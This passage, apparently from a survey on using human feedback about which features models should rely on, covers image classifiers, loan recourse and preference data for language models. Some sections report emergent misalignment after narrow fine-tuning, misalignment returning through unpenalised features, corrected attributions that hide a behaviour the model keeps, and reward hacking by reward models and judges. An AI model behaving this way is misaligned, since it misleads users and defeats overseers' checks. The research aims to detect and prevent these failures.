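The corrected network scored four points lower than the first network on the original images but higher whenever the background no longer predicted the answer. Its attributions covered only the leaf and often highlighted the disease spots, which the first network had mostly made little use of.

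Even so, the network's accuracy fell from 95% to 87% or 82% when the background changed. The network may still have used the background a little, although the attributions no longer showed it, or the flat, artificial backgrounds may have disturbed it in some other way. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

These results came from hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths, including some that people can't see. With ordinary colour images, the network's accuracy fell from 89% to 87% after correction, and no setting of the penalty made it ignore the background completely. The hyperspectral network mainly used light outside the visible range, where the leaf itself provided enough information to predict the disease. The colour images provided less information about the leaf. A penalty can move a model away from a spurious feature only if the remaining features are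 good enough to learn from.

### Passing advice from a simple model to an opaque one

Most of these losses need a model's gradients, and the person's feedback has to refer to the model's own inputs. Such feedback is hard to give to a system that recommends scientific papers, because its inputs may be hundreds of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. *LIMEADE* (Lee, Downey and colleagues, 2020) lets users give advice on a simpler model that approximates the original and uses words or image patches as features.

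Suppose the simpler model explains a recommendation with the word "agents", and the user asks for more papers about agents. LIMEADE finds or creates examples with that feature, labels them as ones the user would like, and retrains the original model on them. It gives more weight to examples that resemble the one the user was looking at, because the advice may apply only to similar examples. For example, a language researcher who likes papers about BERT, a language model, probably doesn't want papers about the gene of the same name.

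With this form of advice, a user marks a feature as evidence for or against a class. In the version that Lee and colleagues tested, the user could not mark a feature as irrelevant. A user who tried to stop the classifier from relying on snow by marking it as evidence against "wolf" would instead teach it, wrongly, that wolves avoid snow.

Lee and colleagues tested LIMEADE on 20 image classifiers, each trained on one positive and one negative photograph. They gave LIMEADE two more photographs with simulated advice, and compared this with adding two more labelled photographs. LIMEADE raised accuracy by an average of 9.33 percentage points, and the extra labels raised it by 8.21. When the classifiers started with ten examples instead of two, LIMEADE lost its advantage, raising accuracy by 0.63 points compared with 0.88 for the extra labels. For each piece of advice, LIMEADE also added 50 similar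 images from an unlabelled collection, and the comparison method did not. Some of its small advantage in the two-example test may therefore have come from these images.

In a study of a paper recommender, all 21 users felt LIMEADE gave them more control than a version where they could rate only whole papers, and 17 trusted it more. But when the researchers replayed data from the public website, advice did not improve the recommendations significantly more than a similar number of ratings. Users can apparently feel more in control of a model without making it much more accurate.

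### Switching off internal features

A program can also act on features that a network has learned. FIND, an early example, shows users word clouds for a text classifier's internal features and lets them switch features off. Teso and colleagues classify these corrections as hard constraints. Once a feature is off, it can't contribute to the output, regardless of the training data. This is more reliable than a penalty, but if the feature responds to both useful and misleading words, the classifier loses both.

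Casademunt and colleagues applied a similar idea to language models in 2025, in a method called concept ablation fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a narrower task. A language model represents a text internally as long lists of numbers, and a concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of those lists. Ablating a concept means subtracting the part of each list that points in its direction. For example, if the list is (3, 4) and the concept's direction is (0, 1), the result is (3, 0). Doing this during fine-tuning stops the model from using that direction to fit the new data.

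Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, use a penalty instead of removing the concept to try to prevent emergent misalignment. This happens when fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving wrong financial advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions too. Much as in the wolf table, labels alone cause this problem because "give bad financial advice" and "behave badly in general" both fit the training examples.

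They first used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the first one's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features whose activity changed most between the original model and a misaligned one. They then tested each candidate by adding it to the original model, to see whether misalignment appeared, and by reversing it in the misaligned model, to see whether misalignment went away. This left 20 features. During new fine-tuning, the penalty for a feature that encourages misalignment was

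max(0, z − z₀)²,

where z is its activity in the model in training and z₀ its activity in the original model. If z₀ is 2, an activity of 1 or 2 costs nothing and an activity of 5 costs 9. The penalty for features that protect against misalignment works the other way round.

Fine-tuning on bad financial advice without the penalty produced misaligned answers to 40% of the test questions. A strong penalty reduced this to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were then incoherent. In six other fields, such as health and legal advice, a more moderate penalty on the same 20 features from the financial model reduced misalignment by 93% on average. It raised the rate of incoherent answers by 2.7 percentage points, and the models still learned the narrow task nearly as well. Penalising random features instead did not work. People played a smaller role here than in the image studies. They chose which behaviour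 to prevent, but the features were chosen using experiments and other language models that judged the answers.

With longer fine-tuning, the misalignment gradually came back despite the penalty. A new search found other features in the same layer that could steer the model towards bad behaviour. Adding them to the penalty kept misalignment lower, which suggests that the model had learned another way to represent much the same thing.

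### Why a corrected attribution does not prove the model has stopped

A model can therefore keep a behaviour while the features someone is watching look harmless. The same problem affects attributions. Friedrich and colleagues measured how strongly three attributions highlighted the patch in the digit images, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | Input gradient | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
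| No correction | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 |
| Penalty on the input gradient (RRR) | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM (RRR-G) | 11.9 | 1.5 | 33.3 |

Each penalty almost eliminated the patch from the attribution it used, but the other two attributions still highlighted it. Someone who checked the RRR network with input gradients would have concluded that the network ignored the patch. This check is close to worthless, because training had pushed the input gradients on the patch towards zero.

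A high attribution score doesn't prove that a model relies on a feature. The RRR network scored 98.8% on test digits with random patches, the same as a network that had never seen a patch. Random patches should have caused more errors if the patch still had much influence on its answers, so LIME probably exaggerated the patch's importance. Attributions can also miss a feature that a model clearly uses. Some Grad-CAM maps of the uncorrected digit network showed no response to the patch, although the network's test accuracy left little doubt that it was using the patch.

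Another weakness of gradients is that they describe only the effect of a tiny change in an input. Suppose a network adds 4 to the score for "wolf" whenever the background brightness is above 0.5, and every training photograph has a brightness of 0.1 or 0.9. A tiny change in brightness never crosses 0.5, so the gradient is zero for every photograph, and so is Ross and colleagues' penalty. But changing the brightness from 0.1 to 0.9 still adds 4 to the score. A real network would have a steep slope instead of a sudden step, but the slope could just as easily lie between the two training brightnesses.

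The more direct test is to change the feature, leave everything else alone, and see whether the output changes. For the wolf classifier, this means putting the same animal on different backgrounds and counting how often the answer changes. For the leaves, an experimenter could put gel from a photograph of a healthy leaf behind a diseased one, which would look more natural than a flat colour. The change has to be as large as the differences that will occur in use. Comparing probabilities as well as answers helps, since a feature can influence the model without changing its answer. Running the same test on the uncorrected model shows how much the correction achieved.

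Changing one feature at a time can miss a model's reliance on features that can replace each other. If either snow or a ski lift is enough to make the model answer "wolf", removing only the snow from a photograph with both won't change the answer. The tester has to remove them together as well as separately. For the same reason, a model that passes the test for snow may still use another sign of winter that nobody thought to change.

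Researchers can run similar tests inside a network with activation patching, which means running two models on the same input and copying part of one model's internal activity into the other. Ustaomeroglu and Qu patched the model whose misalignment had returned. In the layer where they had applied the penalty, they replaced its activity with the original model's at each word of its answers. The misaligned answers disappeared, and incoherent answers and refusals did not increase. The information behind the bad behaviour was therefore still passing through that layer, even though training had penalised all 20 of the features known to carry it.

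## Fitting explanations to what a person cares about

Feature priorities can also shape what a system tells people about a model, without changing the model. Someone refused a loan, for example, may want to know what would get the next application approved. A counterfactual explanation describes a changed version of the input that would have received a different decision, such as the same application with a higher income. Researchers call the changes recourse if the applicant could carry them out. Usually many changes would work, and most programs suggest the smallest, but the applicant may care more about which features change than about the size of the change.

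### A penalty for conflict with the user's knowledge

Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations*, propose a general scheme for taking this into account. Out of all the possible explanations e of a decision, the program picks the one that minimises

agg(penalty(e), incompatibility(e, E)),

where E stands for what the user knows. The penalty is whatever the explanation method already tries to keep small. For a counterfactual, that is the distance from the original input, and for a simple approximation such as LIME's, it is the mismatch with the model. The incompatibility measures conflict with E, and agg combines the two numbers, for example by adding them with weights.

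The definition of a conflict depends on the user's aim. If E is a list of familiar features, the program can count each feature in the explanation that is missing from E as a conflict, which favours explanations in terms the user already understands. To favour explanations that tell the user something new, it can instead count the features that are in E.

Jeyasothy and colleagues' own method, KICE, finds counterfactuals in familiar terms. In their example, a patient at risk of diabetes knows about exercise and weight but not about blood sugar. Advice to run 30 minutes longer and lose 2 kg is more use to this patient than advice to lower blood sugar by 0.5 grams per litre. KICE minimises

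cost(e) = Σ (xᵢ − eᵢ)² + λ Σ (xᵢ − eᵢ)², with the second sum only over features not in E.

Here x is the original input, and λ sets the extra penalty for changing unfamiliar features. To find the minimum, the program tries random points inside an ellipse around x, then in successive layers further out, until the model's decision changes for one of them. The ellipse is narrower along unfamiliar features, so the search reaches large changes to those features later.

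### A refused loan

The same formula works if E lists the features someone is willing to change. Suppose an application is 5 points short of approval. Each extra $2,000 of yearly income adds 2 points, each $1,000 cut from the loan adds 1 point, and both amounts count as one unit of distance. The applicant looks after a parent and doesn't want to work longer hours but could borrow less, so E contains only the loan size. With λ = 3, three possible plans compare as follows.

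| Plan | Rise in income | Cut in loan | Squared distance | KICE cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | $4,000 | $1,000 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 5 + 3 × 4 = 17 |
| KICE | $2,500 | $2,500 | 1.6 + 6.3 = 7.8 | 7.8 + 3 × 1.6 = 12.5 |
| Smaller loan only | None | $5,000 | 0 + 25 = 25 | 25 |

All three plans would get the loan approved. KICE's plan changes the application more than the nearest plan, but requires a smaller rise in income. It would require some rise however large λ was. With λ = 95, for example, the plan includes an extra $200 a year. That may suit an applicant who would rather not work more. If the applicant can't work more at all, the program has to forbid the change, which leaves only the smaller loan. Jeyasothy and colleagues point out that their scheme can also express a ban, by setting the incompatibility to zero for permitted changes and to an arbitrarily large number for all others.

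Counterfactual methods that can change only features the user knows sometimes find no explanation. Jeyasothy and colleagues compared such a method with KICE, which can also change unfamiliar features. They used the features in a small decision tree as a stand-in for a user's knowledge. The stricter method found no counterfactual for 11% of the cases in a breast cancer dataset and 20% in an artificial one. In the remaining breast cancer cases, the squared distance from the original was 22% greater for KICE's counterfactuals than for the nearest ones, but KICE changed the unfamiliar features 83% less. The study had no real users, so it doesn't show whether people understood these explanations better.

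Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, found the same conflict when they added personal limits to recourse. Hard limits, which rule out changes to a feature, could substantially reduce how often the plans worked and how realistic they were. Soft preferences did less harm but didn't stop the program from suggesting changes to the features people least wanted to change, much as KICE's plans still include a small increase in income. Personal limits also revealed differences between social groups in how much effort the plans required and how realistic they were. A system that ignores such limits can hide the fact that some people have no way to get approved, because it still gives them a plan.

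### Finding out what a change costs someone

Budde and colleagues propose asking people about their limits before showing them any plan. People can mark the features they can change, rank those features by difficulty, or give each one a difficulty score. Even a simple mark can be ambiguous, because one change may cause another. For example, someone who can't put more money aside may be happy with a plan in which their savings grow because their income does.

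*GAM Coach* (2023) describes a tool that first shows people five plans. They can then set how hard each feature is to change, the range it must stay within, and the maximum number of features in a plan. After that, they can ask for five new plans.

Most people find it hard to put a number on how hard a feature is to change. *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2020) therefore suggests asking experts which of two features is harder to change, then using the Bradley-Terry model to turn their answers into a cost for each feature. If nine in ten experts say that income is harder to change than the number of bank accounts, the two costs differ by log 9, or about 2.2.

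The model determines only the differences between costs, which causes a problem when a program adds costs together. Costs of 1 for bank accounts and 3.2 for income fit the experts' answers, but so do 11 and 13.2. Suppose one plan requires a higher income and another requires two changes that are each as easy as opening an account. The two easy changes have the lower total under the first pair of costs (2 against 3.2) and the higher total under the second (22 against 13.2). Comparisons of single features can't show which plan is easier, so the program's choice depends on its prior. The costs also represent the experts' overall view, which may not fit an applicant who cares for a parent.

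Both problems become easier if the applicant chooses between whole plans. *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2024) showed in simulation that a program can infer each feature's cost from such choices. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues, 2022) introduced PEAR, which shows a user two to four plans at a time and asks for the best one. PEAR assumes that people choose a plan with probability proportional to exp(−β × cost). After each answer, it updates its estimates of the user's costs and selects the next plans to be as informative as possible.

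In PEAR, one change can also affect the cost of the next, so the order of the steps matters. A degree, for example, may make a better-paid job easier to get. In one of De Toni and colleagues' examples, changing one feature and then another costs 3.5, because the first change raises the cost of the second. By the same formula, the reverse order costs 2.5.

De Toni and colleagues tested PEAR on simulated users and measured how much more effort its plans required than the best plan for each user. They compared this excess effort with that of a baseline program that knew only average preferences. After ten questions, PEAR's excess was 40% to 45% of the baseline's when users chose between two plans and sometimes made mistakes, and 9% to 15% when they chose from four plans and made no mistakes. Real people are unlikely to be that reliable, and comparing four plans is harder than comparing two.

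*Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) describes an interface where users choose between plans and can also set acceptable ranges, but only for the features the program proposes. A person with an unusual constraint may therefore have no chance to mention it.

### What people choose

*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) tested people's preferences using imaginary loan refusals. Each application listed income, credit score, type of employment, education and loan amount. In a pilot study, 20 online workers each read 20 refusals and chose between two plans for getting each application approved. They chose the plan closer to the original application in 63.81% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. In every pair, the closer plan was also the more demanding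 one, according to weights the researchers had made up. The result therefore applies only to pairs where the two measures disagreed, and closeness could match people's choices better or worse for counterfactuals in general.

The researchers' weights matched people's choices even less closely than plain distance did. The workers disagreed with those weights and with one another. One worker ranked credit score second of the five features, next to loan amount, and another ranked it last.

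In the main study, 41 people took part in two video interviews. In the first, they chose between plans for 25 refusals, and the researchers used these choices to estimate each person's weights. In the second, they saw 15 more refusals, each with one plan that was nearer and another that suited their own weights better. They chose the second plan 80.2% of the time. This is good evidence for personal weights, because the weights came from earlier answers to different questions.

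The interviewers also looked for limits by making a plan increasingly demanding until the person switched to the other plan or rejected both. For example, they might raise its target income from $5,500 a month to $6,000 and then $6,500. One participant said that a rise of more than 20% would mean changing jobs. Choudhury and colleagues built these limits into a two-stage model, which discards any plan that exceeds one of the person's limits, then predicts that the person will choose the remaining plan that is least demanding according to their own weights.

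They report that this model predicted choices with 84.37% accuracy, or 27 correct out of 32. Even if the 32 choices were independent, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 68% to 93%. The choices came from the same interviews that inspired the model, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the result. The test included only cases where both plans were within the person's limits, so it didn't test the first stage or show that adding limits improves on personal weights alone.

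Like distance, several other standard measures fit people's judgements poorly. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026), 167 people rated 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Seven common measures, including distance and the number of changed features, generally correlated only weakly with the ratings, and combining more of them didn't reliably help. The study was only large enough to detect strong correlations reliably. But raters also agreed little with one another, so no measure that gives each counterfactual the same score for everyone could have matched them all.

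People may find it easier to state a general preference, such as wanting a plan that is easy or likely to succeed. *T-COL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) translates such preferences into properties of a counterfactual. It treats "easier to do" as closer to the original input, which Choudhury and colleagues' results suggest is wrong for many people. Wang and colleagues tested it mainly with language models that simulated users, so their tests can't show whether closer changes are easier for real people.

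### Selective explanations

A program can also fit an attribution to a person by choosing which parts to emphasise. *Selective Explanations* (Lai et al., 2023) did this with a classifier that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. LIME highlighted the ten words that most influenced each prediction. A second, simpler model then predicted which of those words the reader would consider relevant, and the program greyed out the others. This model learned from roughly 100 judgements per person and represented word meanings numerically, so it could also make predictions about words the reader had never judged.

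In the first experiment, 118 people judged 20 reviews with the classifier's help. Some had first listed the words they considered relevant in ten other reviews, and others had said whether they agreed with the words LIME highlighted. Those who wrote their own lists named only 11.1 different words on average, mostly positive ones, and their explanations often greyed out "best" and "like". Those who reacted to LIME's words approved 51.9 on average. Both groups found the classifier more useful than people who saw ordinary explanations, but they found the task more mentally demanding and were no more accurate.

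The 161 participants in the second experiment didn't have to give any input. The program instead used the majority view of the people who had reacted to LIME's words. With randomly chosen reviews, greying out words raised people's accuracy from 74.6% to 81.8%. It also reduced how often they followed the classifier when it was wrong, from 44.4% to 31.5%. The table breaks down their accuracy, and its last row estimates what their accuracy would be if the classifier were wrong as often as it normally is and people did as well on each kind of review as they did in the experiment.

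| Reviews | Ordinary explanation | Selective explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| Classifier wrong | 55.6% | 68.5% |
| As tested, with half the predictions wrong | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| With the usual 15% wrong | 88.0% | 91.2% |

The improvement falls from 7 percentage points to about 3 at the usual error rate. Lai and colleagues found no improvement when they repeated the test with the 20 reviews from the first experiment, so it may depend heavily on which reviews are used.

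A likely reason for the improvement is that people recognised irrelevant words, such as "this" and "to", that had misled the classifier. When the classifier was wrong, the share of highlighted words that supported the correct answer rose from 35.9% to 43.5%. Most people can tell which words matter in a film review, but Lai and colleagues note that the benefit may disappear when the people giving input know little about the task.

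### When a fitted explanation hides the real reason

The main objection to fitting explanations to a person's priorities is that this can hide features the model used. Suppose the husky classifier relies on snow, but a person says that only the animal should matter, and a program therefore leaves the snow out of its explanations. The classifier then looks sensible, and users see nothing to correct.

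How misleading the explanation is depends on whether the program selects from the full attribution or alters it. Rule C in the wolf table gives shape a weight of 0.5 and background a weight of 1.5. A program that shows only shape's weight would report 0.5, which is true but incomplete. A program that fits a new approximation to the training photographs using shape alone would report a false weight of 2, because shape and background always agree in those photographs. Jeyasothy and colleagues' scheme risks this error when it favours approximations that use only familiar features.

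Reporting how much faithfulness each explanation loses would reveal both problems. Suppose the program checks its explanations on altered photographs where shape and background vary independently. The variance of the model's score is then 0.5² + 1.5² = 2.5, of which shape accounts for 0.25, or 10%. If the program reported that the explanation covers a tenth of the variation, the user would know that something else matters more. The approximation with a weight of 2 has a mean squared error of 4.5, which is worse than the 2.5 from guessing the average score every time.

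The program can also show the full attribution. Lai and colleagues greyed words out instead of removing them, so their results don't show what happens when people can't see the other words. For debugging and other uses where faithfulness is critical, they suggest adding highlights to the intact attribution. They also suggest selecting the features a person would find abnormal, which would put the snow first for the husky classifier.

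Counterfactuals can mislead people even when they are true. An applicant who is correctly told that a smaller loan would be approved may wrongly conclude that the loan's size was the main reason for the refusal. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of credit decisions. Seven assumed that the features in the smallest change that would get an application approved were also the most important in the original decision. This mistake could harm an applicant if the model had counted their age or sex against them. A plan of action should leave out those features because the applicant can't change them, but the applicant would need to know about them to challenge the decision.

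Seeing other explanations did not reliably correct such mistakes. When Xuan and colleagues showed the same people three kinds of explanation side by side, participants often kept their first interpretation and used the other explanations to confirm it. The researchers then built a chatbot that tells users when and why an explanation can't answer their question and shows them one that can.

They tested it with 316 people, who later answered questions about new applicants without the chatbot's help. Some of the questions had no answer in the explanation provided. Among people who saw attributions, those who had never used the chatbot recognised 28.7% of these questions, compared with 49.7% for those whose chatbot only pointed out the explanation's limits and 65.7% for those whose chatbot also provided a suitable explanation. People who used the full chatbot also did better on questions the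 attribution could answer (80.4% against 67.6%), so they hadn't just learned to reply "cannot tell" more often. Results were similar for people who saw graphs of how the score changes with one feature.

The experiment didn't include counterfactuals. For the loan applicant, the same approach would mean explaining that the plan is a way to get approved, not the reason for the refusal, and then showing how much each feature affected the decision, including any the applicant can't change.

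## Adding reasons to preference data for language models

A loan application or a mushroom has a few named features, but nobody can list all the features of a 300-word chatbot answer. Most preference data for language models nevertheless consists of pairs of such answers, labeled with the one an annotator preferred.

Suppose someone asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. Answer A is long and friendly but gives the wrong number of days. Answer B is short, curt and correct, and the annotator picks B. As in the mushroom comparison, the choice alone doesn't show which difference mattered. A reward model could fit this choice equally well by giving curt answers higher scores, and a chatbot trained on those scores would learn to be rude.

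Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, describe this as squeezing many criteria into a single signal. They gave reward models four extra measurements: the answer's length, signs of a refusal, a toxicity score, and how closely the answer matched the prompt in meaning. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset, models that used only the text scored below 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the measurements, the best model reached 0.84. But the researchers, not the annotators, chose the measurements, and none of them covers accuracy, which matters most in the rice example.

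Features of text are also hard to swap without changing other features, as Peng and colleagues pointed out, so researchers collect people's priorities as highlighted passages, written reasons or lists of criteria.

### Marking the text itself

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked in a language model's answers and said why. The model, the fairly small Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answered questions about Yelp reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI research papers. In a pilot, three annotators explained their highlights in their own words. The researchers sorted these explanations into a checklist of 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one, such as factual errors, wordiness or an unsuitable tone.

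Four new annotators then used the checklist on 277 answers. They marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked passages per answer, and ticked 3.8 reasons for each. The highlights averaged about 80 words, so without the ticked reasons it would often be unclear whether the annotator objected to the content or the style. Annotators could also highlight the same words twice, for example to like the content and dislike the tone.

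The language model then rewrites its own answer, revising one disliked passage at a time. Suppose an annotator marks the number of days in answer A as wrong and a later paragraph as too wordy. The first rewrite corrects the number, and the second also shortens the paragraph. Each rewrite is paired with the version just before it and counts as the preferred one, so this example produces two training pairs. The model is instructed to keep the length about the same unless the feedback calls for a change, so the first pair should differ in accuracy but hardly at all in length or tone. The 277 answers yielded 1,303 such pairs.

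CH-Wang and colleagues trained the language model directly on these pairs, without a separate reward model, and compared it with models trained on other kinds of data. They ranked the models by Elo score, a chess rating in which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. Four people made 263 comparisons of answers to 40 new prompts, and a GPT-4 judge made 2,898 comparisons on 138 prompts.

| Training data | Elo, human judges | Elo, GPT-4 judge |
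|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 1383 | 1355 |
| Final rewrites, as examples to imitate | 1377 | 1353 |
| Choices between two answers | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original answer and first rewrite | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original answer and final rewrite | 1612 | 1617 |
| Every step, cut to the same number of pairs | 1620 | 1602 |
| Every step | 1634 | 1629 |

With human judges, training on every step beat training on ordinary choices by 169 points, a win rate of 73%. The size of this advantage is very uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 247 points (51% to 81%). Training on every step was not significantly better than training on the original answer paired with the final rewrite.

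These results don't show how much the annotators' reasons contributed. A language model can also criticise and revise its own answer, and the researchers left a comparison with this approach for future work. They also suggest testing highlights without reasons, where the model would have to infer what was wrong with each passage.

The extra feedback added only 9% to annotation time. Annotators took 455 seconds to mark and compare a pair of answers, and 419 seconds just to choose between them. Highlighting added far more time in Zaidan and colleagues' study of film reviews. The increase may have been smaller here because annotators had to read two long answers and a source document closely before they could choose.

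### Judging models that learn from reasons

A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment of two answers before it names the better one. If training rewards only choosing the correct winner, the assessment can be worthless, because the model may pick the longer answer and then write plausible criteria that favour it. Two papers from 2026, both led by Qiyuan Chen, describe attempts to prevent this by training the model on the reasons for a preference as well as the outcome.

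In *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the model first lists the differences between the answers and labels each one material or immaterial. A wrong number of days would be material, and extra length would be immaterial unless the user had asked for a short answer. The model then turns the material differences into criteria, judges both answers on each criterion, and picks a winner.

To produce training examples, the researchers had a larger model carry out these steps separately. When it wrote the criteria, it could see the prompt and the list of differences but not the full answers, which made it harder to invent criteria to suit a favourite. These examples also supply reference reasons for a second stage of training, in which the reward is

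reward = (1 if the winner is right, otherwise 0) × (sum of match scores) / K,

where K is the number of reference reasons and each match score is between 0 and 1. Suppose there are three reference reasons, and the model matches one perfectly and another halfway. It earns 1.5/3, or 0.5, if it picks the right winner and nothing if it picks the wrong one. Each claim can match only one reference reason, and only the first K claims count. Without that limit, the model listed an average of 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3.

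The researchers call a correct verdict without matching reasons "spurious correctness". Training on the winner alone raised the rate of such verdicts from 11.5% to 21.6%, while the full method lowered it to 5.1%.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, use two other training signals in a method called STEP-GRM. The first comes from a reference list of criteria. The method has the judging model reread its own assessment alongside this list, then trains it towards the words that the list makes more likely. The second signal comes from a separate model that compares the two answers on one criterion at a time and picks the better one or a tie. This model is not shown the overall verdict, so the verdict can't influence its choices. If the judging model picks A on all four of its criteria and the separate model picks A, A, tie and B, the judging model receives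 half the available reward for that part.

The researchers tested STEP-GRM on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people wrote feedback on the answers they compared.

| Training | Right winner | Match with reference criteria | Right verdict on matched criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples only | 72.8% | 30.2% | 58.6% |
| Then rewarded for the winner alone | 74.9% | 27.4% | 54.3% |
| Then trained with STEP-GRM | 76.7% | 35.3% | 65.8% |

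Rewarding the model only for picking the right winner improved its verdicts but made its reasons worse, as in the RIGHTDIFF experiments. Checking only the verdicts would have missed this decline.

People wrote few of these reasons. In both papers, the Qwen3.5 language model wrote the training assessments, and the researchers kept those whose winner matched the existing label. That filter lets through assessments that pick the right winner for the wrong reasons. For the RIGHTDIFF test on HelpSteer3, another Qwen model wrote the reference reasons for pairs on which the human annotators had agreed. The STEP-GRM test has the closest link to people because its reference assessments came from their written feedback. Even there, a language model sorted the feedback into criteria and verdicts. By contrast, people supplied all the highlights and reasons in CH-Wang and colleagues' study, and the model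 only did the rewriting.

Better reasons also don't prove that the model's verdict depends on them. A more direct test would be to change one of the written criteria and see whether the verdict changes.

### Recovering priorities from existing choices

Most preference data has no reasons attached, so some researchers try to infer them from the choices. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method that compresses a preference dataset into a few written principles, which people can inspect for bias. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead look for features that explain the choices, without specifying them in advance.

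Their method first represents each answer as a list of numbers and subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder then describes the difference using 32 features, of which about four are active for any pair. For each feature, a language model reads five pairs in which it is strongly active and describes what distinguishes the answers, such as "uses emojis". A second model applies the description to up to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if the results don't match the feature's activity. They then estimate how well each remaining feature predicts the annotators' choices, after controlling for answer length.

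On the chatbot comparison site LMArena, answers that refused a request won 31 percentage points less often, and answers with headings, lists and bold text won 19 points more often. In HH-RLHF, answers that went along with violent or illegal requests won 14 points less often. A developer who mixes the two datasets therefore trains on partly contradictory priorities.

The features captured about two thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. But as Movva and colleagues acknowledge, the features are only correlated with annotators' choices. In another dataset, answers that stressed sustainability won 34 points less often, which could mean that annotators disliked the subject or that such answers were generally less useful in some other way. A dataset also can't reveal a preference about a feature that never differs between the two answers.

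*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes which behaviours a trained reward model scores highly and tests those descriptions by experiment. A language model, the explainer, compares two answers and suggests behaviours that might explain why one scored higher. Each behaviour is then added to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removed from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. Behaviours that pass both tests become preferred examples for training the explainer, and the rest become rejected examples. For one reward model, this training raised the share of descriptions that passed both tests from 32% to 48%. More than half still failed at least one test, so even a convincing description needs testing before anyone acts on it.

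### Rejecting an unwanted feature

People can object to a priority once it is stated in words. Movva and colleagues used the feature for refusals to find LMArena votes that favoured harmful answers, and relabelled them. Training on the corrected data improved safety by 37% on a standard test of reward models without reducing overall performance.

He and colleagues change the answers and keep the labels. They found six suspicious preferences in one reward model, including preferences for padding, polished language, repeating the user's details, and firmer wording, such as "You should expect around 70% accuracy" instead of "You can expect around 70% accuracy". To remove such a preference, the program adds the behaviour to the answer that people had rejected and trains the reward model to keep ranking that answer lower. If the annotator in the rice example had preferred a plain correct answer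 to a plain wrong one, the program might make the wrong one sound more confident. Confidence would then favour the wrong answer and conflict with accuracy, as the background conflicts with the animal in the photograph of a husky on snow.

The researchers compared this with training on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table gives scores on two tests of resistance to superficial features.

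| Reward model | Test | Original | Ordinary extra data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

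On RewardHackBench, ordinary extra data produced more than half of each gain. Targeting mattered more on JudgeBiasBench, at least for the first two models. Skywork's scores barely changed on either test.

Someone still has to decide which preferences are unwanted, and here a language model did much of the filtering. The decision isn't always obvious. For example, one of the six suspicious preferences was for precise statements of uncertainty, which are padding in some answers but what the user needs in others.

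In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) leave this decision to the person who made the choices. Their program has a language model write reasons for choosing either option in many pairs, then condenses the reasons into ten features, which for films include emotional depth and humour. After each of 20 choices, the program shows the person three inferences about their taste, which they can accept or remove. In another version, they can change the strength of each one, from "skip" to "love".

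In preregistered experiments, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films. A model restricted to the ten features predicted their choices better than one restricted to ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Letting people accept or remove inferences added 4.5 points for dilemmas but had no significant effect for films (−0.7). Letting them adjust the strength of the inferences added 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. People preferred the summaries that used their feedback in every case, even the one where it hadn't improved predictions, so their approval of a description is poor evidence that it is accurate.

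### When annotators disagree

Reasons vary between people even more than choices do. CH-Wang and colleagues had all four annotators mark the same 100 items. Their agreement on which answer was better was moderate (0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but they hardly ever agreed on the exact passages and reasons. Nobody had asked them to mark every fault, so these differences don't mean that they disputed one another's marks, and a program shouldn't treat unmarked text as approved.

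Pooling annotators' choices can hide real preferences. Suppose half of the annotators give length a weight of 2 and the other half give it −2. When two answers differ only by one point on length, we can predict each person's choice with 88% accuracy. A single reward model trained on all their choices gives length a weight of zero, so it gives each answer a 50% chance of being chosen.

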